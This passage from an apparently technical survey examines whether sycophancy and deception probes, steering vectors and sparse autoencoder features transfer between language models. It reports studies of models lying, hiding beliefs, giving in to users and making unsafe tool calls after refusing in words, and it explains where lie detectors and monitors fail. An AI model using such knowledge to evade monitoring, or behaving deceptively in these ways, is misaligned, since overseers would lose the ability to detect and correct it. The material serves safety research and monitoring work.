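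Alpman and Altun tested one behaviour label, for sycophancy. Their prompts included the user's opinion and two answers for the model to choose between. The label was 1 if the model switched its answer to match that opinion, so every model had its own set of labels. The probe had to predict from the last token of the prompt whether the model would switch.

Carried probes did much worse here than on the input labels. For logistic probes, AUROC fell from 0.82 for native probes to 0.62 for carried ones, a retention of about 39%. For mean-difference probes, it fell from 0.78 to 0.71, a retention of about 74%.

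To find out where the loss came from, Alpman and Altun compared four AUROCs:

- a: the original probe on A's activations, scored against A's labels
- b: the same probe on A's activations, scored against C's labels
- c: the carried probe on C's activations, scored against C's labels
- d: the native probe on C's activations, scored against C's labels

The total loss then splits into three parts:

d − c = (d − a) + (a − b) + (b − c)

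The first part, d − a, measures how much easier C's behaviour is to predict than A's. It averages zero when every model serves equally often as source and target. The second part, a − b, is label disagreement, because only the labels change. The third, b − c, is direction loss, because the labels stay the same but the probe is now applied to C's activations.

The split depends heavily on the prompts. The table compares all 300 test prompts with a harder subset in which the user's opinion contradicts the answer that both models would otherwise give.

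| Prompts | Probe | a | b | c | d | Share from label disagreement | Share from direction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Mean-difference | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 31% | 69% |
| All 300 | Logistic | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 64% | 36% |
| Harder subset | Mean-difference | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 98% | 2% |
| Harder subset | Logistic | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 51% | 49% |

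Two models had the same label on 78% of the 300 prompts. Many of these prompts are easy, since a model can't give in to a user who already agrees with it. On the harder subset, agreement fell to 70%. This is a weak match, because two models that usually don't give in will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.26.

For mean-difference probes on the harder subset, the carried probe predicted C's behaviour from C's activations no better than the original probe predicted it from A's (b and c are equal). Running A alone would therefore have given equally good predictions. C's activations did contain more information about what C would do, since the native probe scored 0.91, but the carried probe didn't capture it, even though there was almost no direction loss. The carried probe was probably measuring how tempting a prompt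 is to models in general, which is closer to a property of the text.

These figures come from only 32 factual claims and four models. For mean-difference probes on all 300 prompts, the uncertainty is large enough that the contribution of label disagreement could be zero. The drop for logistic probes is much clearer.

### Why agreement in behaviour does not chain

Suppose A gives in to the user on none of ten prompts, B gives in on the first three, and C gives in on the first six. A and B behave alike on seven prompts, and so do B and C. But A and C behave alike on only four.

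In general, A and C can differ only on prompts where at least one of the two links fails. If A and B agree on a share p of the prompts, and B and C on a share q, then

agreement of A and C ≥ p + q − 1

If agreement is 70% at each of two links, A and C must agree on at least 40% of prompts. If the disagreements at the two links are unrelated, A and C agree on 58%, because with only two possible labels they also agree wherever both links disagree. If both links disagree on exactly the same prompts, A and C agree on every prompt. With three links at 70%, the guaranteed minimum is only 10%.

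| Agreement at each link | Guaranteed after two links | Guaranteed after three links |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 85% |
| 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 70% | 40% | 10% |

A chained probe suffers no more from label disagreement than a directly mapped one. Either way, the probe is trained on A's labels and used on C, so the disagreement that matters is between A and C. Checking that A behaves like B, and that B behaves like C, doesn't establish that A behaves like C. If the probe is retrained on B with B's own labels, the disagreement that matters is between B and C.

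Checking this doesn't require a map. If A's labels still exist, it is enough to run C on the same prompts and compare the answers. Alpman and Altun didn't include sycophancy in their chain experiments, so there is no measurement of how map errors and label disagreement combine over two hops.

### A deception probe carried between families

People would especially like to carry deception probes between models, because good examples of deception are hard to collect. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested this on three small models from different families (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B). The experiment collected honest answers and lies about 24 facts from geography, science and history. In the role-play format, the prompt told the model to stay in character in a story where the true answer was wrong. In the second, a bluffing game, the model had to make the user believe something false and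 could invent its own lie.

To compare the models, Nyoma trained logistic probes on relative representations, here the cosine similarities to 48 neutral anchor prompts.

| What changed between training and testing | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model family | 0.933 |
| Format of the lie | 0.873 |
| Both | 0.821 |

The probe scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on all six ordered pairs of models when only the model family changed. Changing how the model was asked to lie therefore lowered the probe's score more than changing the model did.

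Lie prompts were longer than honest ones, so the probes might have been detecting length. To check, Nyoma added meaningless filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87–0.90. Transfers involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to almost 0, so the probe ranked nearly every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler disturbed Phi-3's activations far more than those of the other two models, so it's unclear whether the original result depended on length or the filler made the test invalid. The evidence that probes transfer when lengths are matched therefore comes from a single pair of models.

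A more basic problem with the labels is that anyone could tell the lies from the honest answers by reading the prompt, because every lie followed an instruction to say something false and no honest answer did. Nyoma kept only facts that a model knew and did lie about, so the labels are correct for that model, but any obedient model would have received the same ones. The experiment is good evidence that a probe for "this model has been told to say something false" can carry across model families. It does not show whether a probe for a model's own decision to deceive would carry, and Nyoma lists the lack of spontaneous lies as a limitation.

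### What deception probes read

The same weakness affects deception probes used only on the model they were trained on. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on three large models. Each model answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first the true and false answers followed different system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, many of the probes failed to separate them.

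Three further tests reversed correlations that usually help a probe:

- Earlier examples in the conversation made the false answer more likely than the true one.
- The character privately held the false belief, without any instruction to state it.
- The false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for instance, the model's two possible answers were "[11]" and "(13)".

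All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on simple facts, including answers that go against an instruction, and it passed all three. The choice of training examples therefore matters a great deal, and a map can't correct a poor choice afterwards, because an accurate map carries over the probe's mistakes too.

High retention can be misleading. All chat models learn to follow instructions, so a probe that mostly detects compliance may carry over between them very well. A probe that detects something closer to lying could be more useful despite lower retention.

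Other studies support this. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, more than the training data or the layer. Matching the probe to the kind of deception could improve performance much more than choosing one probe for every kind. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found that probes on Llama-3.1-8B put much of their weight on surface features of the training set. For reports of insider trading, restricting the probes to a few directions that a language model had judged likely to concern deception in general closed 78% of the gap to an ideal choice of directions, but for deliberate underperformance on tests it closed only 25%.

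### Whether the target is lying

Researchers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The same sentence can therefore be a lie from one model and honest from another, depending on what each model knows. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied such cases in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from four models. In one of its datasets, a user asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question. Llama-3.3-70B replied "I do not know the answer." in 190 cases. In 78 of them it had shown elsewhere that it did know, so the reply counts as a lie, and in the other 112 it was honest. A smaller model might know fewer of the answers, and then some of the replies that were lies from Llama would be honest from the smaller model.

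The benchmark's standard probe scored an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A rule that flags every reply denying knowledge scores 0.92 without using activations, because almost all the lies are denials. A good score on the whole dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise a lie.

Al Zami and colleagues built a "knowledge direction" to try to remove the influence of wording. They put the same denial after questions that a model could answer and after questions that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. For each new model, they rebuilt the direction and checked which questions that model could answer. The direction separated identically worded lies and honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the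 fourth. Because they didn't map the direction from one model to another, a better mapping method wouldn't have prevented the failure.

Labelled lies are also missing for many models. Outside the setting where the model is told to deceive, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) used three kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. Llama had examples of all three, Gemma of only one, and Mistral and Qwen of the other two. Gemma and Qwen share none of the three, so a probe carried from Gemma to Qwen can't be tested on the same one in both models.

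Reusing another model's test prompts is also risky. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a test in which a user claims to be making a biological weapon and demands a one-letter answer to a technical question. A wrong letter from a model that knows the right one would count as deception. But Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which isn't much of a deception because the model admits it at once. In another example, a system prompt identified Gemini as Qwen and seemed to change what Gemini believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere. Smith and colleagues warn that a test designed for one model needs manual checks, and perhaps changes, before anyone uses it on another.

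Harmful behaviour that looks identical can have different causes. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that hides its harmful beliefs with one that sincerely considers them right. The probes detected the first in 96–100% of cases but missed the second. If model A hides its harmful beliefs and model C holds them sincerely, a deception probe carried from A to C will not flag C. That is the correct result for a lie detector, but anyone relying on the probe to catch harmful behaviour would miss C's.

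*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie held the beliefs they denied, and found little evidence that most of them did. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to repeat the phrase. The researchers therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

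Detectors that use activations or output probabilities did far worse on these models, which were trained to lie, than on lies requested in a prompt. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest replies classified correctly) was 0.50–0.65, compared with 0.81–0.85 on the prompted lies. Guessing gives 0.50. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that show up in that reasoning.

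This drop happened without any map between models. A carried probe could match a native probe almost perfectly on instructed lies and still miss nearly all the lies of a target that learned to lie through training. Someone testing a harmful-prompt probe can reuse the source's labelled prompts on the target, and a good result shows that the probe works there. Testing a deception probe first requires establishing which facts the target has learned and when its output contradicts them, and neither a direct map nor a chain provides that information.

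## Steering vectors: reading a concept and changing it

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so a map only has to preserve the probe's scores. A steering vector changes an activation, and so the input to every later layer. Whether a carried vector works therefore depends partly on how the target model's later layers respond to that change. It also depends on the direction chosen in the source model, because the direction that best detects a concept may be a poor one for changing it.

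### Why a good detector can be a poor push

Suppose a model represents each review with two numbers. The first is the review's sentiment plus its length, and the second is its length alone. The best probe for sentiment is (1, −1), which subtracts the length. If sentiment and length are unrelated, the mean difference between positive and negative reviews points along (1, 0), because both groups have the same average length.

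| Direction | Score when used as a probe | Effect of adding it to an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, (1, −1) | sentiment | sentiment +2, length −1 |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | sentiment + length | sentiment +1, length unchanged |

Adding the mean difference to an activation changes only the sentiment, but when used as a probe it can rank a long negative review above a short positive one. The best probe detects sentiment without mistakes, but adding it to an activation also lowers the second number, which represents length. The later layers therefore receive an activation that represents a shorter review as well as a more positive one.

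Sadeghi and Becker state the general relation, which comes from the statistics of brain imaging. Multiplying the best linear probe by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the mean difference. In the example, if sentiment has variance s and length has variance l, the covariance matrix has rows (s + l, l) and (l, l), and multiplying it by the probe (1, −1) gives (s, 0). The probe and the mean difference would point in the same direction if activations varied equally in every direction, but real activations do not. The formula does not determine which direction steers a real model better, because that depends on the later layers.

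In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They varied the correction for scatter within each class to get 14 directions, ranging from a strongly corrected discriminant to the plain mean difference. They used each direction as both a probe and a steering vector.

A stronger push usually changes everything more, so a direction could seem better only because it disturbed the model more. To prevent this, they compared the directions' effects at the strengths where each caused the same small, fixed side effect. They measured the side effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the model's next-word predictions with and without the push, after 200 neutral sentences.

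For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the gap in log-probability between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

The table shows each direction's steering effect as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. λ sets the strength of the correction and is measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. The correction weakens from left to right.

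| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 74% | 100% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 80% | 112% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 107% | 103% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 121% | 129% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 142% | 151% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 127% | 116% |

The best probes lay between τ and 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98. Detection got worse towards the mean difference, where AUROC was 0.60–0.89. In all six rows, steering worked best at a weaker correction than detection did. In Gemma, the extreme case, the mean difference hardly detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) but steered it about as well as any direction in the family.

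The probes' weakness can mostly be explained by their direction. At λ = τ, the probe has a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference. The limit on side effects lets the probe push 1.3–1.5 times as hard as the mean difference, which is too little to make up for the difference in direction. If only the part of a push along the mean difference has an effect, the predicted effect at λ = τ is 33–38% for truthfulness, close to the measured effect in Llama and Qwen.

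For sentiment, directions with a moderate correction beat the mean difference by 27–56% on new data. Much of this gain arose because the probes used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only 24. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short prompts for both, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The best steering direction still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did.

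The best layer for reading a concept can also differ from the best layer for steering it. A truthfulness probe on Llama worked almost equally well at layers 10 and 28, with AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.937. But steering with the mean difference changed the gap between true and false answers by 0.46 at layer 10 and by only 0.01 at layer 28. Sentiment, by contrast, remained easy to steer in the upper layers. A map between the two layers where probes work best may therefore connect layers where steering has very little effect.

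### The same maps carry probes better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker then carried probes and steering vectors between the three models, using ridge maps and the correct rule for each tool. The carried probe used a correction close to the best one for detection, and the carried steering vector was the mean difference. The table compares each carried tool with its native counterpart. For probes, the percentage is how much of the native probe's above-chance AUROC the carried probe kept. For steering, it is the share of the native vector's effect that the carried vector produced.

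| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Steering retained less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count 80% or more as strong transfer and less than 50% as weak. By those criteria, the probe transferred and the steering vector didn't in only one case, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma. Both tools transferred in two sentiment cases, and the other nine cases are inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds.

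The difference is also smaller than it looks, because retention overstates how well near-perfect probes transfer. The probes kept 65–79% of the separation between the classes, and by that measure they did better than steering in 9 of 12 cases. All 12 results come from three models, so a peculiarity of one model would affect many of them. The maps also fitted these texts poorly, which may explain some of the loss in steering. Sadeghi and Becker tried a rotation for probes but not for steering, so it is unclear whether a rotation would have carried the steering vectors better.

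They found the same tendency for a third concept, which depends on what each model knows. They asked each model 4,000 trivia questions and took the mean difference between questions it never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. Pushing a model in this direction made it say "I don't know" more often. Abstentions rose by 18–44 percentage points for wrong answers the model gave inconsistently, but by only 2–5 points for wrong answers it repeated almost every time.

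Carried probes for this concept kept 89–96% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC, while carried steering vectors had 30–79% of the native vectors' effect on the inconsistent answers. The models agreed fairly well on which questions they couldn't answer (kappa 0.56–0.65), much better than Alpman and Altun found for giving in to a user's opinion. This agreement may be why the probes transferred well even though their labels depended on the model.

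If a probe works after being carried to another model, that is weak evidence that a steering vector carried the same way will work. The two tools use different directions and, unless the map is a rotation, need different matrices to carry them. Testing the probe also doesn't show how the target model's later layers would respond to steering. For instance, Alpman and Altun's rotations carried many probes well but failed in preliminary attempts to change a running model.

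Someone who has only a probe could try carrying its direction over and steering with it. Sadeghi and Becker did this with the λ = τ directions, using the steering rule, and got 15–56% of the native mean difference's effect for truthfulness and 60–95% for sentiment. Directions with a weaker correction (λ = 10τ) did better, and for sentiment they beat the carried mean difference in all six pairs. For truthfulness, neither these directions nor the carried mean difference was consistently better, so it is hard to give a general rule about which to carry.

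A carried vector can work even when its cosine with the native vector is low. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but they had 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's mean difference probably lies mostly along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so a vector can differ from it along those directions and still shift sentiment the right way.

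### Larger and smaller models of one family

Many steering experiments carry a vector from a small model to a larger one in the same family. The results are uneven, even though the two models often share a tokenizer and much of their training data, which should make the transfer easy.

Chen and colleagues carried the vectors for response language between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They built each vector from 100 pairs of sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings, then steered the models on 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. The carried vectors clearly worked on average across all the languages. But when they compared the carried vector for each language with the native one, the results clustered near complete success and complete failure, so the average describes few of the languages.

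Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better, plausibly because the maps were made from general internet text, in which the less common European languages hardly appear. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for language.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) needed no anchor texts in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. A language model stores an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores each token as the next one by comparing that vector with its final activation. Their method, Emb2Emb, fits a linear map between the two models' output vectors for 100,000 tokens they share. It then applies this map to steering vectors from the middle of the network, assuming that the layers between there and the output keep roughly the same orientation.

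They used it to steer Llama-3-8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models, for seven behaviours including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. They tested the model on questions with two possible answers and measured how far steering changed its preference between them. They also carried vectors between GPT-2 models to reduce toxic text. Within both families, the models have similarly arranged output vectors. The arrangements in the Gemma 2 models were much less alike, so the shortcut may not work within every family.

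*PRISM* (October 2026) studies a behaviour closer to a practical safety problem. A model with access to software tools can refuse a harmful request in words and still call a tool to carry it out. The study estimated a direction from the activations before each response, giving more weight to inputs that led to unsafe calls more often. It carried this direction from a smaller to a larger model in three model families, then added and subtracted it to see whether the rate of unsafe calls rose and fell as expected. The table gives the change in that rate in percentage points.

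| Larger model | Carried vector, towards fewer unsafe calls | Carried vector, towards more | Native vector, towards more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | not tested | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | −7.7 | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −35.2 | +27.5 | +76.8 |

The carried vector did far better than the native one in Qwen and far worse in Llama. The study chose a strength for each vector separately, and the native Llama vector had twice the strength of the carried one, so these figures don't isolate the loss caused by the map. Qwen's native vector may have done poorly because Qwen rarely makes unsafe calls, which leaves few examples for choosing a layer or estimating a vector. That shortage would also be a reason to carry a vector over, if the source model had more examples.

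Across all the interventions in *PRISM*, accuracy on legitimate tasks changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points, so the vectors did not work by making the models generally worse at using tools. The labels are less certain, because language models judged which calls were unsafe and no human checked them. In an audit of Llama-3.1-70B, two of the judges disagreed on 59% of the 952 doubtful cases, and the estimated reduction in unsafe calls ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge.

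A vector may also change more than its label suggests, like the probe direction that altered a review's length. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) designed a task called "corrupted capabilities" to expose this. A model learns useful knowledge together with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour, and a good intervention must remove the backdoor but leave the knowledge intact. They also tested ordinary backdoor removal and the refusal of harmful prompts, using learned maps between activations in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They report that carried vectors changed the outputs predictably, and that small models can help to align larger ones this way. Finally, they trained maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and used them to switch between the two models' behaviours.

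### Carrying a vector to another family

Murphy and Brostow (November 2026) tested 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. Their vectors don't come from labelled examples. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. If u is the word's output vector and J is the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer, the direction is

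v = Jᵀu

They call the set of all these directions the model's J-space. For each pair of models, they fitted a rotation on the directions of 6,000 words, then used it to carry the directions of 300 other words from one model to the other.

They judged a carried vector by its effects on words other than its own. A push towards "piano" should also make "violin" more likely, and should affect "gravel" less. They compared the carried vector's effects on 2,499 other words with those of the target's own vector. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of effects.

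| Map between the models | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of J-space | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map of J-space | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map of output vectors only | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A rotation fitted on mismatched words gave correlations of zero or less, so the real rotation kept 92% of what the best linear map achieved. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in scale along individual axes, because a rotation that also allowed for each model's own pattern of variation reached correlations of 0.84 and 0.77.

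The method in the last row, like Emb2Emb, ignores the layers between the push and the output. It worked reasonably well in the middle and late layers, but its correlation fell to 0.44–0.48 at a depth of 20–33%, where J-space maps reached about 0.85. Lee and colleagues worked within model families and with other kinds of vectors, so this isn't a direct test of their method, but it suggests that the shortcut gets riskier the earlier in the network the push is made.

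Rotations also matter because a J-space vector has two roles here. It measures how much a small change would promote a word, so it behaves like a probe under a change of coordinates, but Murphy and Brostow use it as a push. Carrying it as a probe and carrying it as a push give the same vector only if the map is a rotation. They argue that normalisation layers fix each model's angles, which makes rotations a meaningful choice. But they acknowledge that this applies to each model separately and doesn't explain why two separately trained models should differ by a rotation.

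The same method carried vectors from language models into models that process pictures. In one experiment, Murphy and Brostow showed Qwen3-VL-2B two photographs of the same object side by side and added a carried vector to one half. The model named the new object in that half in 92% of tests, compared with 100% when they used the model's own vector and 0% when they carried the vector with a rotation fitted on mismatched words.

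Which map did better depended on the strength of the push, so a comparison at a single strength can favour either one. On whole photographs at a low strength, the linear map succeeded in 85% of cases and the rotation in 72%. At a higher strength, the rotation reached 87% and the linear map got worse.

Transfer was much weaker for image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Carried vectors raised the score of the right class in all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, but with only 20–23% of the native vector's effect. They achieved 84–85% of the effect of the best linear map, but that map also had less than 30% of the native effect.

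### Matching more than one layer

Most of these methods match one layer of the source with one layer of the target. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) let each layer of one model draw on all layers of the other, with weights that depend on the prompt. They trained these maps on about 1,000 prompts for 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

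The learned weights mostly linked layers at similar depths, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers. Limiting the map to one source layer per target layer made it worse. The learned map's advantage over matching layers by relative depth was largest between models from different families, and pairs involving Gemma matched worst.

The table compares this method with the same kind of map using fixed relative depth. Retrieval is the share of prompts for which the mapped activation was closest to that prompt's true activation. The probes detect wrong answers to trivia questions.

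| Activations mapped | Retrieval, fixed depth | Retrieval, learned layers | Carried probe, fixed depth | Carried probe, learned layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between equally deep models | 73% | 83% | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| From a deeper to a shallower model | 76% | 85% | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| From a shallower to a deeper model | 69% | 81% | 0.664 | 0.693 |

Learning the layers improved retrieval by 9 to 12 points in every row but raised the probes' AUROC by only 0.004 to 0.037.

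To steer the target model, Sudakov and colleagues map each of its activations into the source model's space, apply the source's steering vector there, and map the resulting change back. Their maps are nonlinear, so the same steering vector can produce a different change for each prompt, and errors in either map can affect that change. If the map back were linear, a fixed steering vector would produce the same change for every activation, and mapping the activation into the source's space first would make no difference.

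They measured success by how much a carried vector changed a model's rate of refusing harmful prompts, used here only to test the maps. Their method beat all the other maps on three sets of prompts, and relative depth came second. A vector built on the model itself served as the upper limit.

### What a carried vector has to beat

A carried vector can change a model's behaviour without carrying the concept, since adding almost any large enough vector changes something. The usual control is a random direction of the same length. In *PRISM*, random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls in the larger models by at most 1.6 points, so nearly all the carried vectors' effects look real by this standard.

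A stricter control casts doubt on one of them. The study shuffled the labels before estimating the direction, so that the vector no longer depended on which inputs had led to unsafe calls. In Llama-3.1-70B, this shuffled-label vector raised the rate of unsafe calls by 46.5 points, while the carried vector raised it by 27.5. The shuffled-label vector is still a weighted average of real activations, so it probably lies along directions in which activations vary a lot. These directions can strongly affect behaviour, and a random direction among thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with them.

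Sadeghi and Becker similarly found that mean-difference vectors computed from shuffled labels, once carried to another model, had cosines as high as 0.66 with the native vector. In 10 of the 12 cases, the real carried vector was closer to the native one than 95% of the shuffled versions were. The exceptions were the two sentiment vectors carried into Gemma, which still steered well. Shuffled-label vectors are therefore most useful as a control when testing behaviour, where a vector that carries the concept should clearly outperform them.

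The map needs its own control, such as the mismatched words in Murphy and Brostow's experiments. Without a map, one would expect transfer to fail. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) took a direction related to refusal from LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked words over several rounds. The direction did not transfer reliably to Llama-3-8B, which writes one token after another, although such directions transferred well between English and Chinese within one diffusion model. They conclude that the two architectures represent safety constraints differently. They may be right, but a fitted map is needed to distinguish a different representation from the same one in different coordinates.

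### What a second hop would add

Sadeghi and Becker and Murphy and Brostow all measured their vectors after a single hop, so the effect of a chain has to be estimated. The crudest estimate multiplies the shares that survive each hop. The table shows the figures for every route through the three models in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment. Only the direct figures are measurements, and the rest are products of them.

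| Route | Truthfulness, direct | Truthfulness, two hops | Sentiment, direct | Sentiment, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen, through Gemma | 64% | 30% | 93% | 58% |
| Llama to Gemma, through Qwen | 44% | 34% | 72% | 65% |
| Qwen to Llama, through Gemma | 54% | 33% | 65% | 49% |
| Qwen to Gemma, through Llama | 53% | 24% | 70% | 47% |
| Gemma to Llama, through Qwen | 62% | 37% | 70% | 53% |
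| Gemma to Qwen, through Llama | 69% | 40% | 81% | 65% |

By this estimate, no chain for truthfulness would keep even half of the native effect. The real figures could be better if both hops would remove the same part of the vector, because that part is lost only once. They could also be worse, because ridge maps weaken the same kinds of directions at each hop and can rotate the vector further each time.

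Multiplying has a more basic problem. The second figure in each product measures how well the intermediate model's own mean difference transfers, but a chain passes on the vector that arrived from the source. The two vectors can be very different, as the sentiment vectors carried into Gemma show. A vector that steers Gemma well but points away from Gemma's own mean difference might transfer to Qwen better or worse than that mean difference does. Testing how well the vector steers Gemma would not show which.

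Sending a vector to another model and back cannot replace testing it on the target model. When Chen and colleagues started processing a text in Gemma-2-2B and finished in Gemma-2-9B, the prediction error was 39% higher than that of the 9B model alone. But mapping the 2B model's activations to the 9B model and back, then finishing in the 2B model, raised the error by less than 1%. They had trained the two maps to undo each other, so the round trip could succeed even though the mapped activations worked poorly in the 9B model.

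Rotations are the most promising maps for carrying steering vectors along a chain, because they avoid the shrinkage and did nearly as well as the best linear map in Murphy and Brostow's tests. However, those tests used vectors for single words, so the results may not hold for a behaviour such as truthfulness.

Every chain also needs the vector's strength set again for the final model. Sadeghi and Becker set it by the side effect on each target, *PRISM* by the target's behaviour on separate scenarios, and Chen and colleagues by the target's typical activations on text in the new language. Even these direct transfers therefore relied on measurements from the target. If those measurements include labelled examples, building a new vector on the target may take little extra work. Chen and colleagues needed only 100 pairs of sentences for each language, and with that many examples, building a new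 vector would usually be easier than testing whether a chained one works.

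## Sparse autoencoder features: what counts as the same feature

A sparse autoencoder feature can both detect a concept and push a model towards it, so the problems of carrying probes and steering vectors apply to features too. But many models already have their own feature dictionaries, so instead of carrying a feature's directions from model A into model C, a researcher can look for the matching entry in C's dictionary. What people have learned about feature 4,012 in A would then apply to, for example, feature 907 in C. This only works if the two are the same feature, and researchers use at least four tests of sameness, which can give conflicting results.

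### Four tests of sameness

| Test | What it compares | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The features' decoder directions | Both directions in the same coordinates |
| Firing | How strongly each feature responds to the same texts | The same texts run through both models |
| Description | Written labels for the two features | A good label for each |
| Effect | The change in the output when each feature is removed | Running the rest of the model after each removal |

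Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three of these exactly and leave descriptions aside. Direction similarity is the cosine between the decoder directions. If f_j and f_k are the strengths of the two features on a token, and E stands for the average over many tokens, firing similarity is

E[f_j f_k] / √(E[f_j²] E[f_k²])

The cosine similarity between two features' activation strengths is 1 if the strengths are always proportional and 0 if the features are never active together. Effect similarity is the cosine similarity between the changes in the model's output when each feature is removed by subtracting its contribution, f_i d_i, from the activation.

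Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have a direction similarity of 1 and a firing similarity of 0, or the reverse, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. For example, one feature might add a "polite" direction on English text and another might add the same direction on French text. Their directions match, but a monitor that used the French feature in place of the English one would never fire on English text. Two other features might fire on exactly the same insults but add perpendicular directions. They are interchangeable as detectors, but steering with them could have quite different effects.

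The effect test depends on both firing and direction. If the later layers acted as one fixed matrix J, effect similarity would equal firing similarity multiplied by the cosine between Jd_j and Jd_k. Features that rarely fire together would then have low effect similarity. Perpendicular directions could still have the same effect, because J can map both to the same output change. Real layers aren't linear, so this is only an approximation for small changes.

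The description test is the easiest for features to pass by accident. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well, although few of the features reappeared when they repeated the training.

The direction test works between two models only after a map puts both features in the same coordinates. It is therefore easiest to apply to two autoencoders trained on the same layer of one model, with different random starting weights.

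### Two dictionaries for one model

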